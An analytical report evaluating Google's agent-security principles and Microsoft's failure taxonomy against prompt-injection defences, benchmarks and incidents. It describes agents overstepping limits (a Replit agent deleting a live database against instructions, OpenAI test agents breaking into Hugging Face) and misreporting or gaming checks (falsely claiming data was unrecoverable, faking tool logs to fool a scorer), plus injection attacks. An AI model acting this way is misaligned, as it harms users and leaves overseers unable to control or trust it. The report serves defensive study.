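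In Díaz and colleagues' example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. The chair therefore needs the user's consent, while a $60 ink cartridge presumably goes through without confirmation. The engine blocks a $1,200 laptop even if the user explicitly asked for it, so the user must buy it personally or raise the limit. The rule holds even if an attacker completely controls the model, because the engine compares the price with the limits and ignores the model's reasons.

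The attacker could still make six $90 purchases, spending $540 without triggering a question. A $45 monthly subscription costs the same over a year. An engine that keeps a running total would catch the purchases, and one that multiplies monthly prices would catch the subscription, but someone has to think to write both rules. Every new tool brings more cases like these, which is why Google considers complete policies hard to write for agents with many possible actions. The engine guarantees only that it will apply its rules, including badly written ones.

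Some actions are hard to regulate even with careful rules. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a report and email the summary to a colleague. The assistant reads a document and then sends an email. It would do the same if it followed a hidden instruction in the report to send confidential data to a stranger. A rule that considers only the order of the actions has to allow both emails or block both.

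The engine could also check the recipient and allow only addresses that the user typed. That would stop the stranger, but it would also stop the assistant from sending the summary to everyone on an attendance list. Díaz and colleagues suggest a milder rule. An agent that has just processed data from a known suspicious source would need the user's approval to email anyone outside the company. This rule interrupts the user less often, but it would not stop an attack sent from the hacked account of a trusted supplier.

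### Models that judge inputs and plans

Google's second layer uses models to handle such cases. One technique is adversarial training, in which developers train the agent's model on many examples of attacks so that it ignores or flags malicious instructions. The training often relies on markers that separate the user's commands from outside text. Ye and colleagues found that models don't reliably follow such markers, so the training makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

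Guard models are usually smaller models that classify what goes into the agent or comes out of it. A guard model might flag an invoice that contains a sentence addressed to an AI assistant, even if the sentence is new and a filter for known phrases would miss it. But a guard model that checks for instructions would probably not flag an invoice whose only problem is a forged account number.

A model can also examine the agent's whole plan and estimate how likely the plan is to cause harm. For example, opening the payroll, creating a public link and emailing the link are ordinary actions, but together they look like a leak. If the estimate is high, the system can send the plan to a person for review or have the policy engine apply stricter rules. In the case of the report and the email, the estimate could supply the context that the fixed rule lacks.

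These techniques make attacks harder, but Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks can still manipulate the models and that the models' failures are hard to predict. They therefore consider this layer inadequate on its own for critical or irreversible actions.

Google supports both layers with continuous testing. Regression tests check that earlier fixes still work, and variant analysis tests altered versions of known attacks. Red teams simulate attacks, security reviewers audit the system, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting flaws. Testing is especially important for the model-based layer because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers didn't intend, while fixed rules such as spending limits stay the same.

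### How Chrome combines them

Chrome is Google's most detailed public example of this approach. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the protections for an agent that uses Google's Gemini model to click and type on websites for the user. The model that plans these actions reads the pages, so a prompt injection in any product review or advertisement could reach it.

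Google added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each proposed action against the user's goal. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the agent tries to open their email, the critic should veto the action. The planning model then has to find another way, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user. The critic sees only a description of the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly.

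This isolation makes the critic harder to manipulate, but it also limits what the critic can detect. If a fake review leads the agent to choose an overpriced T-shirt, adding that shirt to the cart still matches the user's goal. The critic would probably approve the action, and the user would have to notice that the price was too high.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. An agent shopping for dinner might read a recipe site and fill a cart at a grocery site, but have no access to the user's bank in another tab. A separate function that receives no web content decides which sites are relevant. Chrome initially used only the list of sites where the agent may read, click and type, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected users' tasks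 before tuning them.

Other parts of the design are fixed rules. To prevent leaks, Chrome restricts the web addresses the model writes to known public ones. It also asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model never sees the password. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" first. Recognising such a step on an unfamiliar page takes judgement, so this protection is less certain than the list of sensitive sites.

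Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers, including Chrome, in January and February 2026. The same-origin policy normally keeps one website from reading another's content in the same browser. The researchers found that Chrome met the preconditions for an attack in which a malicious page uses the agent to get around this policy, provided the page's prompt injection succeeds. Keeping websites separate then depends on the agent resisting injection.

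They demonstrated the complete attack only on OpenAI's Atlas browser, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have bypassed Chrome's critic or other filters. But the boundary between sites was weaker in practice than in Google's full design, perhaps partly because of the simplified list of sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised users to be cautious with AI browsers and placed Chrome among the more powerful and therefore riskier ones.

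By August 2026, Google had added controls for companies. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes rules against data leaks that apply to both agents and employees, and a browser history that marks pages the agent visited in the background. The history helps with observability because employees can otherwise easily miss what happened in a tab they never opened. Berschadski also writes that Chrome requires explicit approval before any high-stakes action, which is a firmer promise than Parker's.

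These protections don't cover every agent that can control Chrome. Many outside agents use interfaces built for automated software testing, which give them almost unlimited control without supervision. According to Europa Press's *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026), Chromium engineers are working on a restricted session for such agents. An agent would start with only default permissions and have to request access to specific sites and commands. The user could see which tabs the agent controlled, withdraw its permissions or stop it.

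The proposal is at an early stage and has the usual weakness of fixed rules. If an agent is allowed to click on a page, the system can't tell an ordinary button from one that deletes data. A website could label its buttons, but a malicious site could label them falsely.

### Identities, a gateway and a refund agent

At its 2026 Google Cloud Next conference, Google announced controls for companies that build their own agents. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* describes Agent Identity, which gives an agent a cryptographically protected identity separate from any employee's, so an administrator can see whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. Google also previewed access boundaries, which block an agent from specified resources whatever other permissions it receives. These boundaries directly apply the 2025 principle that an agent's powers need an enforceable limit.

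Agent Gateway checks connections between agents and from agents to tools. According to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, an identity establishes which agent is making a request, and a registry lists the tools and other destinations the company has approved. The gateway checks the registry before allowing a connection, so an agent that reads about a new tool on a web page can't use it unless the company has approved it. These checks apply only to traffic that the company sends through the gateway.

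Several of these controls were still in preview when Google announced them. Google described access policies that can require human approval as "coming soon", and Google Cloud's documentation now explains how to create them. These policies are one way for customers to build the confirmation step that the first principle requires.

Google also published the code of a customer support agent that handles refunds, which Help Net Security describes in *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*. Zero trust means designing a system assuming that any part of it could be compromised. In the demonstration, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and to run code that reveals the server's secrets. The agent's instructions could forbid both, but Google doesn't treat instructions to a model as a security boundary.

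Three controls outside the model limit the damage:

- A gateway checks prompts and tool calls against fixed rules, including limits on transactions, so it can block the $10,000 refund.
- Code written by the agent runs in an isolated environment without network access, and the system stops it after five seconds.
- The agent signs every change to the database. If someone later alters a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alarm.

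In the demonstration, the transaction limit has to stop the attack, because the tricked agent would sign the $10,000 refund itself. The signature protects against tampering after that. Neither control would stop a customer from claiming a $149 refund for a product they never returned. Google's demonstration shows developers how to build fixed controls, but it doesn't measure how often those controls would stop new attacks or block honest customers.

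### A judge model at the enforcement point

On 20 November 2026, Google released a preview of semantic governance policies, which let a company write its rules in plain English. A judge model checks whether each proposed tool call complies with them.

According to Google Cloud's documentation, Agent Gateway intercepts any reply in which the agent's model proposes a tool call, before the agent can act on it. The gateway uses the agent's identity to find the relevant rules and sends them to the judge with the proposed call and the conversation so far. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user wanted and follows the company's rules. If it passes both checks, the agent receives the call unchanged. Otherwise the system replaces it with a denial.

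In Google's example, a company's finance team uses an agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The company's one rule is that unpublished quarterly results may go only to company addresses until the earnings release, regardless of urgency, seniority or confidentiality agreements.

In the first of three calls, an employee asks the agent to send the results to the company's controller, and the judge allows it. An ordinary filter could also have checked the controller's address, but the judge can use the conversation to recognise that the email contains unpublished results, even if the file has an uninformative name.

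The second email goes to an outside investor, with a copy to the employee's personal Gmail account. The employee asked for this, but the company's rule overrides the request. In *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*, Faisal (2026) explains that the judge denies the whole email, not just the personal copy. Checking the user's intent isn't enough, because the user can be the one breaking the rules, as in this case.

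The third call, which would delete draft forecasts, comes from an instruction hidden in a planning document. The judge denies the call because the employee never asked to delete anything. Switching off deletion for this task, as Google's second principle recommends, would protect the drafts even if the judge made a mistake.

The judge can also lack a fact it needs, such as the date of the earnings release. Google advises companies to put such facts in the agent's system instructions. If the company postpones the release by a week and nobody updates the date, the judge could allow an email that the rule should block.

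Google has changed what it means by "policy engine" in the new system. In 2025, Díaz and colleagues reserved the term for deterministic software, which had the advantage of setting predictable limits that people could test and audit. Google Cloud now uses the term for the service that runs the judge, so a probabilistic model makes decisions where the original design relied on fixed rules. As with Microsoft's Guardian Agents, one model supervises another.

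In a statement quoted by Pogorelec, Google software engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns that verdicts may vary. Sehrawat recommends starting with a dry run, in which the system records its verdicts without blocking anything, and using the policies alongside other controls. The fixed access rules still apply, so a mistaken approval from the judge can't give an agent access that those rules deny.

Even a small error rate can disrupt many tasks. If the judge wrongly denies 1% of legitimate calls and the errors are independent, about 18% of tasks that take 20 calls will have at least one wrong denial. Making the judge more lenient would reduce these denials but probably let more attacks through.

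Some of Google's suggested uses would also work better as ordinary code. In one documentation example, the judge blocks an $89 refund because the company's limit is $75. Software can compare the two numbers without error, as the gateway in the refund agent does. A judge is more useful for checks that are hard to write as code, such as whether a manager's message counts as approval of an invoice.

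The judge also has only two verdicts, allow and deny. The 2025 engine could also ask the user, which suits unclear requests. In another of Google's examples, a user tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". If a supplier then asks for a copy of a contract, it is hard to say whether sending it matches the user's intent. A company that wants a person to decide has to add a separate approval step.

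Another weakness is that the new judge receives the conversation history, while Chrome's critic receives only a description of the proposed action. That history normally includes tool outputs, so the judge may read the same malicious email that misled the agent. An attacker could then try to write text that misleads both models.

The system also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece while the model is still writing. Many chat products stream their answers so that users don't have to wait. A company that turned on the policies but left streaming on could wrongly believe that its agent was being checked.

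### What tests show

Google DeepMind tested defences for its own models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), first against a fixed set of attacks and then against adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. The researchers also trained Gemini on attacks and tested Gemini 2.5 with this training alone and with other defences added. Model-based defences generally perform worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

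Training did not make Gemini 2.5 safe enough to rely on without other defenses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was later the most vulnerable model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Google's newest models may be much more resistant. PromptArmor, a security firm that sells protection against such attacks, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have recorded a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If true, that is encouraging about the model, but it doesn't show how well the controls around it work.

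CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's critic, relies less on the model's resistance to attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a planning model that sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call tools or change the program. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may see it.

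Suppose the user says "pay the supplier's latest invoice". The planning model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. An instruction hidden in the invoice to forward the user's mail can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the invoice. A forged account number could still get into the payment, but the labels let a policy require the user's approval before money goes to an account whose number came from an email.

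AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, tests such defences in simulated email, banking, travel and office applications. *AutoDojo* (2026) used three of its environments to compare fixed attacks with attacks adapted to the defence:

| Model and defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
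| GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 28.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Adapting the attacks made no difference to CaMeL with these models, probably because the attacker's text never reached the model that made the plan. But GPT-4o-mini completed fewer than half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, and few people would pay for an assistant that fails most of its tasks, even if it is secure. The newer GPT-5.4-mini did much better, which fits the prediction in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that CaMeL will reduce task completion less as models get better at planning and writing code.

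CaMeL's results also depend on the type of attack. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that made agents accept false data instead of new instructions. Without a defence, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded. CaMeL's separation of the two models reduced this to 25.0%, and adding its normal policies reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1%. A strict version stopped every attack by also tracking when untrusted data influences a decision without being copied into the result.

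The strict version is less practical than its perfect score suggests, because complete policies are much harder to write for a real company than for a benchmark. Díaz and colleagues described the same difficulty for policy engines. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it repeated tests of CaMeL. With policy checks on, the system blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the system used the model MiMo-v2.5.

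Separating control from data doesn't stop every attack. If the user asks an agent to make whatever payment a document specifies, the document legitimately determines where the money goes. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that attacks through such documents are outside CaMeL's scope, and that similar systems have the same limit. The user has to check the document, or a rule has to restrict which accounts the agent can pay.

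Researchers have also extended CaMeL to systems with several agents, where an injection can spread from one agent to another. According to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026), James Peters-Gill and colleagues reported that no attack succeeded on their multi-agent benchmark. On a separate benchmark, agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks with Multi-CaMeL than when each agent had its own safeguards. That drop is much smaller than the one in the AutoDojo results, but the two aren't directly comparable because the baseline agents here already had safeguards.

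AgentDojo scores also call for some caution. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of the benchmark's attacks overwrite information the task requires. In one case, the injection replaced the details of a bill the user wanted to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task under any defence. The benchmark can also count harmless behaviour as a successful attack. In a travel task, the attack counted as successful when the agent merely quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text.

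Faisal reports that Google plans to test its semantic governance policies on AgentDojo. As of early December 2026, Google doesn't seem to have published any results showing how often the judge stops an attack. A useful test would include attacks written to persuade the judge as well as the agent, and would count the legitimate calls the judge blocks.

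## How well the two documents describe real incidents

Both documents can be checked against four incidents from 2025 and 2026. Researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's and Google's assistants, a coding agent deleted a customer's database, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an evaluation. Matching these incidents to Microsoft's entries and Google's principles takes some interpretation, and neither company made the matches given here.

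### Two attacks hidden in ordinary messages

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. The security firm Aim Security made it public in June 2025. An attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and produce an answer that sent private data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

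The cause was indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft's taxonomy covers well, but none of its 34 entries describes how the data got out. The data leaked when the employee's screen loaded an image whose web address contained it, so the agent never called a tool to send it. Díaz and colleagues come much closer to describing this in Google's paper, where they warn against displaying an agent's output without cleaning it first.

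Google's three principles are less helpful here than that specific warning. There was no tool call for a policy engine to check and no action for anyone to approve. The principle of limited powers would have helped only if Microsoft had also applied it to the displayed answer, for instance by stopping answers from loading images from outside servers.

In August 2025, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security firm SafeBreach presented an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. They hid instructions in a calendar invitation, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. A harmless later message, such as a thank-you, triggered them. The researchers used this method in a demonstration apartment to switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler.

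This was also indirect prompt injection. It fits session context contamination too, one of the categories Microsoft added in 2026, because the hostile text entered the conversation before it did any harm.

Google's second principle would probably have stopped the demonstrated attack. Answering a calendar question or a thank-you doesn't require control of a boiler, so an assistant with task-based permissions couldn't have carried out the hidden instructions. The protection would have been weaker if the user had then asked Gemini to dim the lights, because the home controls would have been active while the hidden instructions were still in the conversation. A confirmation step could protect the user in that case, but it isn't clear whether Google would count opening the shutters as a critical action.

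Both groups of researchers had reported their findings privately in early 2025, before Microsoft and Google published their documents. These two cases therefore show that the documents can describe known kinds of attack, but the cases are poor evidence that either company foresaw the attacks.

### A database deleted during a freeze

The third case is a better test of foresight. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

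The two hypothetical database deletions in Microsoft's taxonomy both depend on incomplete or ambiguous instructions, whereas the agent in Lemkin's case violated a clear instruction.

Excessive agency is the closest entry, but it fits only partly, because the agent had enough direction but too much access. Insufficient isolation also applies, because the coding agent could reach live data while working on changes. The false statement about recovery could count as hallucination. A developer who looked only at the two database scenarios might respond by writing better instructions, which would not have helped Lemkin.

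Google's paper fits this case very well. Its first principle requires a person to explicitly confirm before an agent deletes large amounts of data, and its second would have blocked the agent's access to the live database during a freeze. If software outside the model had enforced either rule, the deletion would have failed even though the model did not follow its instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

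Observability would have helped with the false report, because a separate record of actions and backups would have shown that the data could be recovered. A user who relied on the agent's account might have given up on the data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

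*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found one another through an internal store of software packages, which they turned into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

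According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's platform. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained internal credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The outside investigators did not check the extent of the break-in, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it.

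The two accounts differ on why the agents carried out the attack. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes and did not need the attack to achieve their own aims.

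No person directed the attack, which makes it hard to place in Microsoft's taxonomy. It probably best matches the safety failure in which an agent puts its goal ahead of the safety of users "or other systems". The attack also fits insufficient isolation, since the agents reached systems far outside their intended scope.

The best match is therefore in the safety column, but the event was a break-in that security staff had to handle. OpenAI had the same difficulty. It acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incidents, and is now specifying which teams must respond together.

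Part of the cause also lies outside the taxonomy's scope. OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded the main model for getting around restrictions. In one case, an agent had to set the time of a social media post but had no function to do it. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. The taxonomy mostly excludes such model weaknesses, so a team that examined only the agents' tools and message board would miss the training problem.

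### What Google's principles would have changed

OpenAI's setup departed from all three principles, though following them might not have prevented the break-in.

Google's first principle requires an agent to distinguish its controller's instructions from everything else it reads. On the message board, agents took work from other agents, none of which was an authorised controller. One coordinator, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Google also calls for separate agent identities, but OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package store. In May, agents had used that credential to build an earlier message board without exploiting any flaw.

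The second principle would have required tighter limits on the store and on routes to the internet. However, the agents escaped through previously unknown vulnerabilities, so a correctly written permission could still have failed. OpenAI concludes that least privilege and isolation remain vital but no single control is fully reliable. It now puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work.

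Observability failed even though OpenAI received warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the store had broken down, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't recognise how much the communication between agents mattered.

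The break-in began four days later. OpenAI detected new suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Google's third principle makes such warnings possible, but it doesn't cover who must act on them or when a test has to stop. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

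OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about their plans. But the claim rests on a test that OpenAI ran itself, when it already knew the outcome of the incident.

The logs were another weak point. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had developed a way to run one command while the record showed another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report reconciles them. Google's paper says developers should protect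 private data inside logs but doesn't mention protecting logs from the agent.

There was also far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The report still has value because its main findings rest partly on examples they checked by hand, but these problems show how difficult it can be to observe agents at this scale.

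### Where the fit is poor

| Incident | Harm | Microsoft entries that fit | Google principles that would have limited the harm | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Company data at risk; no known victims | Indirect prompt injection | Limited powers, if applied to displayed answers | The leak needed no tool call |
| Gemini calendar attack, 2025 | Researchers controlled devices in a demonstration | Indirect prompt injection; session context contamination | Limited powers; human controllers | Household actions may not count as critical |
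| Replit, 2025 | Live database deleted, then recovered | Excessive agency; insufficient isolation; hallucination | Human controllers; limited powers; observability for the false report | The user's instruction was clear |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Commands run on 41 production workers; four private repositories copied | Putting the goal before safety; insufficient isolation; excessive agency | All three, each only in part | No attacker; the agents acted as a group |

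The two prompt injections fit Microsoft's taxonomy best. Both had an outside attacker, and most of the taxonomy's security entries are about attacks of that kind. Of the 16 security entries in the first version, 13 describe or require someone with malicious intent. The exceptions are excessive agency, loss of data provenance and insufficient isolation, though the scenario for insufficient isolation also has an attacker. Six of the seven entries added in 2026 involve an adversary or a compromised agent, and the seventh, capability disclosure, can happen without either.

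But the Hugging Face incident involved several of the mechanisms those entries describe. Agents on the message board had problems with impersonation and began signing their messages cryptographically, which is close to what Microsoft recommends for high-risk systems. They also replaced a trusted software package in OpenAI's store with their own version, in what OpenAI calls an attempted supply-chain attack. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement. The agents' heavy use of the store had already made it unavailable once, which is similar to the failure in Microsoft's entry on resource exhaustion.

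Bryan and colleagues were therefore largely right about what can go wrong between agents, but they defined the possible causes too narrowly. Much of this could be fixed by slightly rewording each entry so that readers consider whether an attacker or the agent itself could cause the failure. A team testing its own agents would then be more likely to consider a case like this one. OpenAI's guidance for companies that deploy agents already does this, stating that controls must keep working when agents are "mistaken or misaligned".

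Google's definition of a rogue action covers unprompted misbehaviour, so it fits the Replit and Hugging Face cases as written. The principles' weakness is that they apply to one agent at a time. Díaz and colleagues write that situations with several users or agents "require careful consideration", but the advice that follows is about agents that several people share and doesn't cover agents that discover and help one another.

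Limits on each agent don't necessarily limit what a group of agents can do. At Hugging Face, one agent found the exposed credentials and posted them, and another was the first to run commands on the company's systems. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An agent working alone would have had little reason to do that, and could not have used the information after its run ended. So developers also have to ask what all their agents could do together, which services the agents share, and whether someone can stop them all at once. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a particular evaluation across the company.

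These findings don't apply directly to commercial products, because the main model was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product reduced the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a rare failure could still occur several times.

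### Harms that rarely become incidents

Google's paper does not cover emotional attachment to an agent, biased treatment or an organisation's loss of knowledge, all of which Microsoft's taxonomy lists. The four incidents can't show whether these entries are needed. They became public because something dramatic happened, whereas a company whose staff slowly lose the knowledge to do its accounts has no single event to report.

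Applying Google's three principles would not catch most of these harms either. The scheduling agent in Microsoft's taxonomy, which gives employees outside the United States worse working hours, could have a human controller, use only its permitted calendar functions and log every meeting, and still treat people unfairly. The principles include no instruction to compare results across offices.

Loss of knowledge can also undermine Google's principles. Bryan and colleagues point out that people who no longer understand the work may be unable to give meaningful consent, even when an approval request contains all the necessary information. An accountant who hasn't prepared accounts for five years might approve a wrong entry they would once have noticed. Google's first principle assumes a controller who can judge what the agent proposes, so a company that wants to follow it has to maintain that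 ability.

### How much the documents promised

Neither company claimed to cover everything. Bryan and colleagues state that their list is not exhaustive, and Microsoft calls the revised version "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Users are meant to ask whether each failure can happen in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. Used this way, the entry on insufficient isolation could have led a team to examine a shared package store, even though the entry describes a different scenario.

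This defence works less well for coordination between agents. A list is most useful when it covers what people would otherwise forget, and few testers would think to check whether thousands of supposedly isolated agents might find one another. Microsoft published its revision in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the revision could not have taken the case into account. Microsoft has promised further updates, and unsanctioned cooperation between agents is now an obvious candidate for a new entry.

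Google's paper is subtitled "An Introduction" and concentrates on security. That is a good reason to leave out emotional attachment and most questions of bias, but a weaker one for saying so little about groups of agents. In the opening pages, Google predicts "fleets" of agents operating at scale, and anyone who plans to run such a fleet needs at least a warning that limits on each agent may not limit the fleet as a whole.
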